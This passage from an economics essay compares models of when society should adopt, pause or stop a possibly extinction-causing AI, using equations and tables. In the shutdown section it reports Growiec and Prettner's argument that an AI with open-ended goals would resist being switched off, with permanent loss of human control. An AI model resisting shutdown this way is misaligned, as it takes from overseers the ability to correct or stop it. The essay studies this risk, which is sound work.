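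Once the AI is running, the same dependence makes it harder to stop. If a shutdown would return society to its old standard of living, society has more to lose from one each year the AI runs. If none of the gains would survive a shutdown, a planner who found the AI worth starting would never want to stop it.

Growiec and Prettner consider a more extreme case in which an AI that runs a fully automated economy stops working. By then people no longer understand its technology and cannot operate or maintain the factories it built. They have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly amid violent conflict, and may fall back to primitive technology. If they have come to rely on the AI heavily enough, the shutdown could threaten their survival.

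Jones also assumes that switching off the AI ends all the danger. One of the threats in his slides is a person who uses AI to design a virus more lethal than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. That design would still exist after the AI was switched off. The effect of this leftover danger depends on whether it grows with use. If one year of use creates as much of it as forty years, it acts as a one-off risk of starting, and the limits of 10.5, 1.4 and 0.7 percent apply. The planner then either never starts or stops at the usual time. If every year of use adds more, it acts like a higher hazard and shortens the run. A leftover risk of 0.7 percentage points for each year of use, on top of the 1 percent hazard, would rule out the AI for any γ.

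### Whether anyone could switch it off

Jones leaves aside how society could shut down an AI. According to the lecture summary from Markus' Academy, the spread of AI is harder to control than that of nuclear technology, and the SIEPR article on his work describes a rush toward a future in which AI can't be turned off.

One obstacle to shutting down the AI is that individual users would still want the growth it brings. At the planner's stopping date, another year of use would make everyone who survived 10 percent richer. A company that kept its AI running would collect much of its own share of that gain, while all of humanity would bear the danger. Jones says in his slides that AI laboratories do not take into account the risks they impose on everyone else. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people could leave such an opportunity unused for long, because competitors willing to use it would pull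 ahead.

The AI might also prevent the shutdown. Growiec and Prettner argue that an AI pursuing almost any open-ended goal would try to stay on, since it could not achieve the goal otherwise. They expect that people could not switch off or reprogram such a system once it controlled the most important decisions. They think the loss of control would be permanent because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones.

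A planner who sees a fixed chance that the shutdown will fail can treat it as another one-off risk. If failure means extinction, the planner should start the AI only if that chance is below 10.5 percent under logarithmic utility or 1.4 percent with γ = 2. These limits are somewhat too strict, because at a hazard of 1 percent a year people would live with the AI for a century on average before it killed them. If the chance of failure is acceptable and does not depend on how long the AI has run, it does not change the best stopping date.

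The chance of failure probably increases with time, as people hand over more decisions and the AI becomes more capable, so the planner should stop earlier. This affects the 40-year run more than the 4.5-year run, which might end before people had given up much control. If Growiec and Prettner are right, the planner may be unable to stop an AI powerful enough to transform the economy. The planner could then decide only whether to start it, and the hazard would last as long as the AI did.

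## Extinction risk that lasts, grows or arrives later

If nobody can switch an AI off, the danger may continue, or even begin, long after adoption. Economists have modelled four patterns of risk over time. In Jones's second model, the whole risk falls at the moment of adoption. With a constant hazard, the chance of extinction is the same every year forever. With a rising hazard, the danger grows with consumption, as the side effects of a larger economy build up. In the fourth pattern, the AI is harmless until a known date and then kills everyone.

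The table shows the highest level of each risk pattern that a planner would accept in the baseline, where AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent. The top row is Jones's cutoff, and the other rows come from applying his utility function to the other patterns.

| When the danger comes | What the planner limits | Limit, γ = 1 | Limit, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at adoption | Probability of extinction | 36% | 4.9% |
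| Equally in every year | Annual hazard | 0.75% | 0.10% |
| Zero at first, then rising with the logarithm of consumption | Yearly increase in the annual hazard | 0.020 points | 0.0022 points |
| On a known date, with certainty | Earliest acceptable date | 77 years | 152 years |

In the last three rows humanity is certain to die out eventually, and the planner adopts the AI anyway.

### A constant hazard

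With an annual hazard h, the chance that anyone is alive to enjoy year t is e^(−ht). Multiplying this by the discount factor e^(−rt) gives e^(−(r+h)t), so a permanent hazard works like a higher discount rate. It applies only to the future with AI, so the highest acceptable hazard solves

7/(r + h) − 1/(r + h + g_AI) = 325 when γ = 2,

v/(r + h) + g_AI/(r + h)² = 350 when γ = 1,

where the numbers on the right are welfare without AI. The solutions are 0.10 and 0.75 percent a year. At the lower hazard, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average and face a 9.5 percent risk of extinction in the first century. At the higher one, it would survive for 133 years on average and face a 53 percent risk in the first century.

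The timing of the risk affects how a planner should use expert estimates. A 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is twice the cutoff for γ = 2. The same 10 percent spread evenly over a century is about 0.105 percent a year, and the planner would be nearly indifferent even if that hazard continued forever.

When utility is bounded, faster growth justifies only a slightly higher permanent extinction risk. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the highest acceptable risk would rise to 1.9 percent a year under logarithmic utility, but only to 0.13 percent with γ = 2, where utility is bounded. Even an immediate singularity would justify no more than 0.15 percent a year in the bounded case.

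Under logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 2 to 0.1 percent raises the acceptable one-off risk from 36 to 75 percent but lowers the acceptable permanent hazard from 0.75 to 0.11 percent a year. The acceptable hazard falls because a permanent hazard eventually takes away the late growth that a patient planner values. With γ = 2, greater patience lowers both limits, and the acceptable permanent hazard falls to 0.0005 percent a year.

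The planner would accept a much higher annual extinction risk if the risk were temporary. If people made the AI safe after 20 years, the planner would accept up to 0.30 percent a year until then with γ = 2, and up to 2.6 percent with logarithmic utility. Over the 20 years, the total risks are 5.8 and 40 percent, slightly above the cutoffs for a one-off risk because some of the danger comes later.

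### Certain extinction at a later date

Growiec and Prettner ask how far away certain extinction must be for a planner to adopt the AI that brings it. With a 3 percent discount rate and growth that rises from 1.75 to 30 percent, the planner requires at least 42 years between the AI takeover and extinction under logarithmic utility, 196 years with γ = 1.5 and 379 years with γ = 2.

The last two dates are equivalent to their cutoffs for immediate extinction. When utility is close to its ceiling, the years after date T make up a share e^(−rT) of the value of an endless future. Certain extinction at T is then as bad as an immediate extinction risk of e^(−rT). At a 3 percent discount rate, that share is 0.28 percent after 196 years, which equals the one-off risk the planner accepts with γ = 1.5. The late dates therefore depend on the same very high value of a year of life. With v = 6 and everything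 else unchanged, the planner would accept extinction after 63 years with γ = 1.5 and after 85 years with γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts out safe but might become lethal after 50 years, when people can no longer correct its goals. If there is also a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, their planner with γ = 1.5 accepts a 1.2 percent chance of this later disaster. That is more than four times the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, because the delay reduces the loss by 78 percent. In the common baseline, the same delay raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 13 percent with γ = 2 and from 36 to 68 percent under logarithmic utility.

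A planner acting for humanity would accept certain extinction if it came late enough, because the planner discounts the future. With γ = 2 in the baseline, AI adds about $670,000 to the value of each person's future. Extinction in 152 years would destroy about the same amount, because at a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a year of life then has one twenty-first of the weight of a year today. With a constant population, that 2 percent is pure time preference, so the planner gives future people less weight only because they live later. The risk of extinction from other causes could justify a rate this high only if humanity could expect to last just another 50 years without AI.

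A planner who does not discount would reject the AI in all these cases. Growiec and Prettner point out that an endless future then has infinite value, while a future that ends at any date has finite value. The same argument rules out any permanent hazard from AI, however small. But it assumes that humanity would otherwise last forever. Even a small constant hazard from other causes makes humanity's expected lifespan finite. If that hazard is 0.01 percent a year and the planner has no other reason to discount, then with γ = 2 the planner would accept certain extinction from AI if it came after about 75,000 years, by which time humanity would almost certainly have died out from other causes.

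### Hazards that rise with consumption

Growiec and Prettner also model side effects that build up as an AI-run economy grows, such as pollution, new ways to start a catastrophic war, or the psychological harm of living without meaningful control. They assume that the AI's goals became fixed before anyone recognised these dangers, so it spends nothing on reducing them. People cannot turn the AI off, whereas the planner in the run-then-stop model can.

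In one version, the annual extinction hazard is ε log C, where C is consumption in multiples of the subsistence minimum and ε sets how strongly consumption affects the hazard. When consumption grows at a constant rate g, the hazard rises by εg every year. With 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and logarithmic utility, the planner accepts an ε of up to 0.00087. The implied starting consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, so the highest acceptable ε gives a hazard of 0.9 percent a year at takeover and 2.2 percent after 50 years.

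When γ is 1.5 or 2, Growiec and Prettner report an acceptable ε of approximately zero for every combination of growth and discount rates, and they conclude that the planner with γ = 1.5 should never adopt such an AI. "Never" is slightly too strong, because a perfectly safe AI would be better than no AI, so some small hazard must be acceptable. Repeating the calculation with their parameters and γ = 1.5 gives a limit for ε of about 0.000004, or a hazard that starts at 0.004 percent a year. They note that solutions very close to zero are below the precision of their numerical method. But the method also misses a larger solution for logarithmic utility, 5 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, where they report approximately zero and direct calculation gives about 0.0002.

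In the other version, the hazard approaches a maximum as consumption rises. At 30 percent growth, it gets close to that maximum within a decade, so the results are similar to those for a constant hazard. The next table compares these results with the highest constant hazard that the same planner would accept if v were 6.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest acceptable maximum hazard, Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable constant hazard, v = 6 |
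|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 1.5 | 0.009% a year | 0.54% a year |
| 2 | 0.00004% a year | 0.25% a year |

Most of the extreme caution for γ above 1 therefore comes from the assumed value of a year of life. But bounded utility would make a rising hazard hard to accept in any calibration, because the danger keeps growing after extra consumption has almost stopped adding to utility. In the common baseline with γ = 2, raising AI-driven growth from 10 to 30 percent halves the acceptable ε, because the hazard rises three times as fast while the benefit is only slightly larger. Under logarithmic utility, the same increase in growth raises the acceptable ε by about a fifth.

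### When faster progress is safer

The models discussed so far assume that a future without AI carries no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) question that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping progress is dangerous too, and faster progress may reduce the total risk because safer technologies arrive sooner and society sooner becomes richer and more willing to pay for safety.

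Their argument depends on where the risk comes from. State risk comes from being at a given level of technology and accumulates as long as society stays there. Transition risk comes from advancing to a new level. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to AI and calls transition risk "step hazard". A deployed model might act against its developers' intentions in any month, so the state risk depends on how long it is in use. Training a stronger model carries step hazard because nobody yet knows its properties. In Gan's model, developing AI more slowly leaves the total step hazard unchanged but adds months of state risk.

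Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, give the mathematics. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, the cumulative hazard is

X = ∫ h(A)/s(A) dA,

where s(A) is the speed of progress at level A. The probability that humanity survives forever is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and therefore halves the risk incurred there. This is true even if technology is about to become more dangerous. Faster progress then raises the annual hazard sooner, but society also gets through the dangerous period sooner.

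Stopping forever at a level with any state risk makes extinction certain, and the same reasoning applies to going back. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that returning to the world of 1924, which may have been safer than today's, would mean reliving the nuclear standoffs of the past century. After enough repetitions, a catastrophe would be almost inevitable.

Adding transition risk can change the result. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1 percent a year until technology has advanced about 7.4-fold, after which it is safe. Suppose also the transition hazard is 0.1 percent a year when technology grows at 5 percent. The next table shows the cumulative hazard if the transition hazard rises in proportion to the growth rate, and if it rises in proportion to its square.

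| Growth rate of technology | Years until safe | State risk | Total, proportional transition hazard | Total, squared transition hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 10% | 14% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 40 | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 20 | 2% | 6% | 10% |

In the proportional case, the transition risk is 4 percent at any speed, so faster growth is always safer. In the squared case, the safest growth rate is 5 percent. The safest rate can be finite when the transition hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the newer version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk below the safest rate, because faster progress raises consumption and lowers risk. Above that rate, faster growth increases the risk, as in Jones's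 models.

Faster technological progress can improve the odds of long-run survival only if the yearly risk of extinction, or hazard, eventually falls toward zero, and does so quickly enough that the yearly risks have a finite sum. Otherwise, extinction is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that growing wealth could meet this condition. In their model, society can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, and by assumption it can always become safer if it holds consumption constant and spends all additional output on safety. Because the value of a year of life rises with income, people spend a growing share of output on safety as they get richer. The hazard first rises and then falls.

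Under this policy, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/time, which is so slow that the yearly risks add up to infinity and extinction is eventually certain. With γ above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially. The preference that makes a planner reluctant to gamble on AI therefore also makes a rich society willing to pay for its long-term survival.

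Safer technologies and policies must also keep pace with the dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology raises the hazard while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. With a starting hazard of 1 percent a year, a society whose technology grows with the square root of time might face a cumulative hazard of 2 percent over its future. If technology instead grew with time to the power of 1.5, extinction would be certain, because safety measures would fall too far behind technology.

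An AI boom could resemble this counterexample if it advanced AI capabilities faster than the means of controlling them. The rising-hazard AI in Growiec and Prettner's model would also prevent people from redirecting spending toward safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a society that responds optimally, and they warn that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also say their argument does not count against regulating the use of risky technologies.

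Even when faster progress is safer, the gain may be small. In one illustrative simulation with γ = 1.5, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving forever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried an extinction risk above 1.1 percent, it would make long-term survival less likely.

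A planner who discounts the future also cares about when the risk comes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure cumulative risk, which counts a catastrophe in 20 years and one in 1,000 years equally. If all the risk is transitional and proportional to the speed of progress, faster progress leaves the total risk unchanged but makes it come sooner. At a discount rate of 2 percent and with constant utility, extinction in 20 years is about 1.5 times as bad as extinction in 40 years. The benefits of faster growth must be large enough to offset the harm from earlier risk.

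Existing dangers also raise the permanent hazard that the planner would accept from AI. In the baseline with γ = 2, if society faces a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year without AI, and AI would replace it with a different permanent hazard, the planner would accept up to about 0.2 percent a year.

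## Pausing or paying to lower the risk before adoption

A planner who can wait has the option to adopt AI later, once safety research has made it less dangerous, rather than adopting it now or refusing it forever. Society can also spend money on safety while AI development continues. Both options reduce the danger, and finding out how large it is would be an additional benefit.

### When another year's wait is worth it

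Suppose the one-off extinction risk is δ today and would be lower by Δ in a year. Waiting raises the chance of survival by Δ, and survival is worth U_AI, the welfare of the future with AI. The planner should therefore wait another year if

Δ × U_AI > r(1 − δ)U_AI − u(c) − (1 − δ)a,

where a is what a year of ordinary growth adds to U_AI. The right side is the benefit postponed. Receiving the AI future a year late costs r(1 − δ)U_AI. But people still live through the year of waiting, which is worth u(c), and they start the AI era slightly richer.

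In the common baseline with a risk of 3 percent, the right side is 6.63 − 6 − 0.16 = 0.47 with γ = 2, and 10.67 − 6 − 0.97 = 3.70 under logarithmic utility. These are years of consumption at today's level, so a year's delay costs about $19,000 per person in the first case and $148,000 in the second. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 3.4 years of consumption with γ = 2 and 5.5 under logarithmic utility. A year's pause is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.14 percentage points with γ = 2, or 0.68 points under logarithmic utility. Those cuts are about one-twentieth and just under a quarter of the initial 3 percent risk.

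Under logarithmic utility, almost all of the loss from waiting comes from discounting, because the pause delays a very large gain. With γ = 2, discounting accounts for only about a quarter of the loss. The rest arises because ordinary growth makes people richer during the pause, which leaves less for AI to add.

The next table shows how long the planner should wait if the risk falls continuously at 10 or 20 percent a year.

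| Risk today | Rate at which it falls | Best pause, γ = 1 | Risk at adoption | Best pause, γ = 2 | Risk at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% a year | None | 3% | 8 years | 1.4% |
| 3% | 20% a year | None | 3% | 7 years | 0.8% |
| 10% | 10% a year | 5 years | 6.1% | 23 years | 1.0% |
| 10% | 20% a year | 6 years | 3.3% | 13 years | 0.7% |

At a risk of 10 percent, a planner with γ = 2 who had to choose once and for all would refuse AI. With the option to wait, the planner would instead adopt it after 13 to 23 years. At 3 percent, the same planner would adopt immediately without the option to wait, but an eight-year pause is worth about another $70,000 per person. Faster safety progress shortens the pause in this case because the risk falls to an acceptable level sooner.

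A more patient planner has more reason to wait under either utility function. With a discount rate of 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, a year's pause is worthwhile even if it cuts a 3 percent risk by only 0.07 percentage points under logarithmic utility, or by less than 0.01 points with γ = 2. A very patient planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 75 percent risk if the only alternative were never adopting AI, but would also wait years for a small reduction in that risk.

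All of this assumes the risk falls during the pause. If some of the risk can never be removed, the planner eventually gains nothing by waiting, and should refuse AI altogether if the remaining risk is above the cutoff.

### Houlden's pauses

Houlden added a pause to Jones's run-then-stop model. The pause lowers the annual extinction risk once the AI is running. Consumption grows at 2 percent a year during the pause and after the shutdown.

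He first considered a six-month pause for an AI that raises growth to 30 percent and carries a hazard of 1 percent a year. He assumed the pause would lower the hazard to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In his results, the pause raised welfare only when γ was close to 1 and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases, the delay reduced welfare by more than the added safety raised it, with losses of around 0.4 percent.

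The losses for higher γ are hard to reproduce. Repeating the calculation with γ = 2 and a hazard that falls to 0.9 percent gives a gain of 0.2 percent at discount rates of both 2 and 5 percent. The planner runs this AI for only two to four years, but lowering the hazard by 0.1 percentage points in each of those years is still worth more than six months of faster growth.

Houlden then let the planner choose how long to pause, assuming that the hazard falls exponentially at 10 or 20 percent a year during the pause. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which would lower the hazard from 1 percent to 0.6 and 0.27 percent, respectively. In many other cases the planner did not pause, and he concluded that pausing required rapid safety progress and either a low γ or a low discount rate.

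In August 2025, Houlden posted a correction. The original code had searched for a local optimum, a choice better than those close to it, and could miss a better one further away. He reports that new code finds optimal pauses longer than zero, so the original pause lengths, including the zeros, are unreliable.

The results below come from solving the problem again with the baseline utility functions, a 2 percent discount rate, 30 percent growth and a hazard that falls 10 percent a year.

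| Risk aversion (γ) | Best pause | Annual hazard after the pause | Total risk without a pause | Total risk with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 years | 0.16% | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 14 years | 0.24% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 15 years | 0.23% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The planner pauses for more than a decade in every row. Greater aversion to risk therefore does not remove the case for a pause, as the original results suggested. A higher discount rate makes the pause much shorter. At 5 percent, the best pause is just under four years with logarithmic utility and two and a half years with γ = 2.

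The planner with logarithmic utility now waits longest, although the same planner would not wait at all for a one-off risk of 3 percent. They wait here because they want to run the AI for 70 years without a pause and for more than 500 years after one, and a lower annual hazard reduces the risk in each of those years. The longer run also raises the total risk, as can happen in Jones's original model. The rows for γ = 2 and 3 are more informative, because five centuries of 30 percent growth is not a realistic forecast.

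Houlden cautions that pausing alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that a pause would have to come with investment in safety. His model includes no such investment, and the hazard in it falls simply as time passes.

### How much to spend on safety

In his paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that society will develop AI without pausing. The planner decides how much of society's income to spend on making AI less likely to kill everyone.

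Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which lowered GDP by nearly 4 percent. Many experts think that advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would have been willing to pay 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

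The value of a statistical life leads to a similar conclusion. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the American GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, and how much they should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce it.

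Jones models this with a single period of T years, at the end of which a one-off extinction risk is realised. People divide their income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and more spending lowers the risk δ(x). They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where V is the value of the life that remains after the period and β discounts it. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar consumed. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

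s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c),

where η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. In words, the right amount to spend depends on how well spending works, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. With an η of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and remaining lives worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8 percent.

For his main results, he assumes that spending could in principle remove half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. He also assumes that the danger is ten years away, γ is 2, and people care only about their own lives. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. This falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also give some weight to a future generation as large as the present one.

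Since nobody knows the true parameters, Jones also draws them at random 10 million times from wide ranges.

| Simulation | Average spending (share of GDP) | Runs with at least 1% of GDP | Runs with no spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 0 and 2%, selfish | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Risk between 0 and 2%, some weight on the future | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Risk between 0 and 10%, selfish | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

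Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. He repeats this conclusion in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version. In most of the runs where optimal spending is zero, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

These numbers in the January 2025 draft are a problem because they imply that people would pay more than twice what the added safety is worth to them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses. In his calibration, this spending lowers the extinction risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

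The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Income and spending in the model cover a ten-year period, but the value of life is measured in single years of consumption. The model therefore understates the cost of spending tenfold relative to its benefit. Calculating with this mismatch reproduces Jones's figures for periods of 5, 10 and 20 years.

If both are measured in the same units, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best choice is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones's optimal spending of 8.3 percent of GDP then applies to a 5 percent risk instead of 0.5 percent, and his 15.8 percent applies to a 10 percent risk instead of 1 percent. In the selfish simulations with risks of up to 2 percent, spending anything is justified in only about 15 percent of the runs.

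That weakens the claim that pure self-interest justifies large spending against a 1 percent risk, but other arguments still support Jones's conclusion. Giving some weight to future generations, as in his second simulation, brings the baseline answer back up to 2.7 percent of GDP a year. A risk at the survey medians of 5 or 10 percent is also enough. The assumption about effectiveness may also be too pessimistic for small budgets. If society funded the most promising safety research first, a small budget might remove far more risk per dollar than one equal to a whole year's GDP.

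### Why Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay more

Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up at most 87.5 percent of consumption to remove a 10 percent extinction risk entirely and with certainty. Jones's figures are very different, but they are not directly comparable because they give the best amount to spend when money removes only part of the risk.

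Their figure corresponds to a permanent payment out of an economy that grows at 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent. Under logarithmic utility, losing a share τ of consumption forever lowers welfare by −log(1 − τ)/r. Setting this equal to the expected loss from extinction gives

τ = 1 − e^(−δ r U_AI).

The next table changes their assumptions one after another, keeping each change in the rows below it.

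| Assumptions | Share of consumption given up forever |
|---|---|
| 10% risk, 30% growth, a year of life worth 11 years' consumption | 87.5% |
| A risk of 1% | 19% |
| Consumption that stays at today's level | 10% |
| A year of life worth 6 years' consumption | 5.8% |

The last row is close to Jones's $100,000 per person, which is equivalent to permanently paying 5.4 percent of consumption at the same discount rate. Most of the gap therefore comes from the size of the risk, and much of the rest from the value of a future with very fast growth. Growiec and Prettner's normalisation of utility greatly distorts their results when γ is above 1, but it matters less here.

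A planner with bounded utility is the least willing to accept a dangerous AI and would also give up the most consumption to make it safe. With γ = 2, a year of life worth six years' consumption, and the same growth and discount rates, this planner would give up 88 percent of consumption forever to remove a 10 percent risk and 43 percent to remove a 1 percent risk, compared with 80 and 15 percent under logarithmic utility. Extra consumption adds little to the utility of people who are already extremely rich, so they lose little by giving up a large part of their consumption.

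The same comparison applies to a pause. In the baseline with γ = 2 and a 3 percent risk, a year's delay costs the equivalent of $19,000 per person. If safety spending could reduce the risk by as much for less, the planner should spend the money and keep the original adoption date.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

The waiting condition and Houlden's model assume how far the risk falls during a pause. Gan instead derives it from how an AI laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, which lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

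Gan considers a regulator who promises to cap the hazard of catastrophe in any month. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than a year later than it would have at full speed, since a longer delay could let a rival take the lead. Gan asks when the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

The numbers are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, going at full speed from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task takes 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe along the way. Strict outside assessment of the risk would cut that probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats this second case as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce this reduction, a month of safety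 research at the usual level of effort must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

By the end of the 18 months, the hazard of operating the AI without any safety knowledge would be 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario implies, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

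One policy comes fairly close to that limit. The laboratory spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow that path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the scenario. At exactly 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent when the laboratory develops at full speed and safety research is as productive as in the scenario.

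Customers receive nothing from the laboratory until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. If research is as productive as the scenario implies, seven and a half months of initial safety work are enough, and the loss can be as low as 4.1 percent.

Gan derives a condition for a short pause that closely resembles the planner's waiting condition, except that the cost of delay is further danger and not lost consumption. A month's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe if

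m × A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current AI in operation for that month. At the start of the scenario, the AI is not yet very dangerous and almost all the hazard lies ahead, so a month's pause is very valuable. By month 16, pausing with the usual amount of safety research makes matters worse, because the existing AI is already dangerous and little of the development remains to be protected.

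How fast the laboratory learns during the pause also depends on how it uses its computing power. It learns about twice as fast as usual if it moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, and half as fast if it uses all its computing power to serve customers.

In the scenario, a 12-month pause works best if it begins immediately. Starting later helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained from today's models also loses value as AI advances. If half of that knowledge became obsolete during development and the strongest models made research three times as productive, the best time to start would be month 9. Pausing then would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The advantage of waiting is small in this example, but the ceiling becomes much harder to guarantee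 when early knowledge loses value.

Gan does not convert risk into consumption, so the model alone cannot determine how much delay is worth accepting. The waiting condition suggests that the delay is clearly worthwhile in this scenario. If every catastrophe meant extinction, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be more than enough to justify a year's delay, and the policy cuts it by 67 points. But the remaining 8 percent risk is above the 4.9 percent cutoff for γ = 2, so a planner with bounded utility would refuse the AI even after the year of safety work unless the risk could be lowered further. Gan defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive, and the cutoff for that outcome depends on how bad their lives would be.

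## Adopting gradually while learning how dangerous AI is

Safety research can make an AI less dangerous, but a society can also learn how dangerous the AI already is. Several economists have modelled this learning by treating the danger as fixed but unknown, with beliefs about it that change as evidence comes in. The evidence may arrive with time, or only when people use the technology.

Evidence is valuable only if it can change a decision, and it matters most before irreversible decisions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, starts from a standard result in economics. Before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff, a firm should usually demand more than a positive expected return, because investing gives up the option to wait.

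The main models of learning deal with damage that society survives. Their results do not automatically hold for extinction, and some of them reverse.

### Evidence that arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide the economy into many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology with faster growth. The technology may cause a disaster, which would damage every sector using it and leave some of them unable to switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

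If the technology is disastrous, the disaster has a fixed chance of striking each year, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster therefore makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) start with a 20 percent probability that the technology is disastrous and a 5 percent annual chance that the disaster strikes if so. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent.

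If the two technologies start out equally productive, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output in a year, where Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and old technologies. On the right, μλ is the current annual chance of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss if the sector is stuck, which is the old technology's output plus damage of D times the new technology's output. Both are discounted at r, and they grow at g_O and g_N respectively.

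Sectors with small potential damage switch first, and the most dangerous ones wait until a disaster has become very unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a discount rate of 4 percent, ordinary growth of 2 percent, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50 percent chance of getting stuck. They find that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Solving their condition gives the dates in the table.

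| Growth of the new technology | First sector switches | Half have switched | All have switched | All, if firms decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 | Year 31 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

The faster-growing technology arrives earlier in the safest sectors but takes longer to spread. In a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times output, the net losses from getting stuck are worth 143 years of current output at 2.6 percent growth and 1,000 years at 3.8 percent. Delay also forgoes relatively less when growth is fast, because most of the benefit lies far in the future.

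This result depends on how damage scales. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth speeds up adoption if the damage is a fixed amount. It also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. The abstract of the 2023 version omitted the condition that the damage must be large, which the journal version added.

The last column shows what happens when firms decide and ignore part of the harm to others, following an illustration in which a firm's own damage is the square root of the social damage. The government could tax firms for the expected harm they ignore, or create what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. A single tax rate cannot correct the order of adoption if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as AI-generated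 disinformation might be for a social media company.

### Waiting for evidence about extinction

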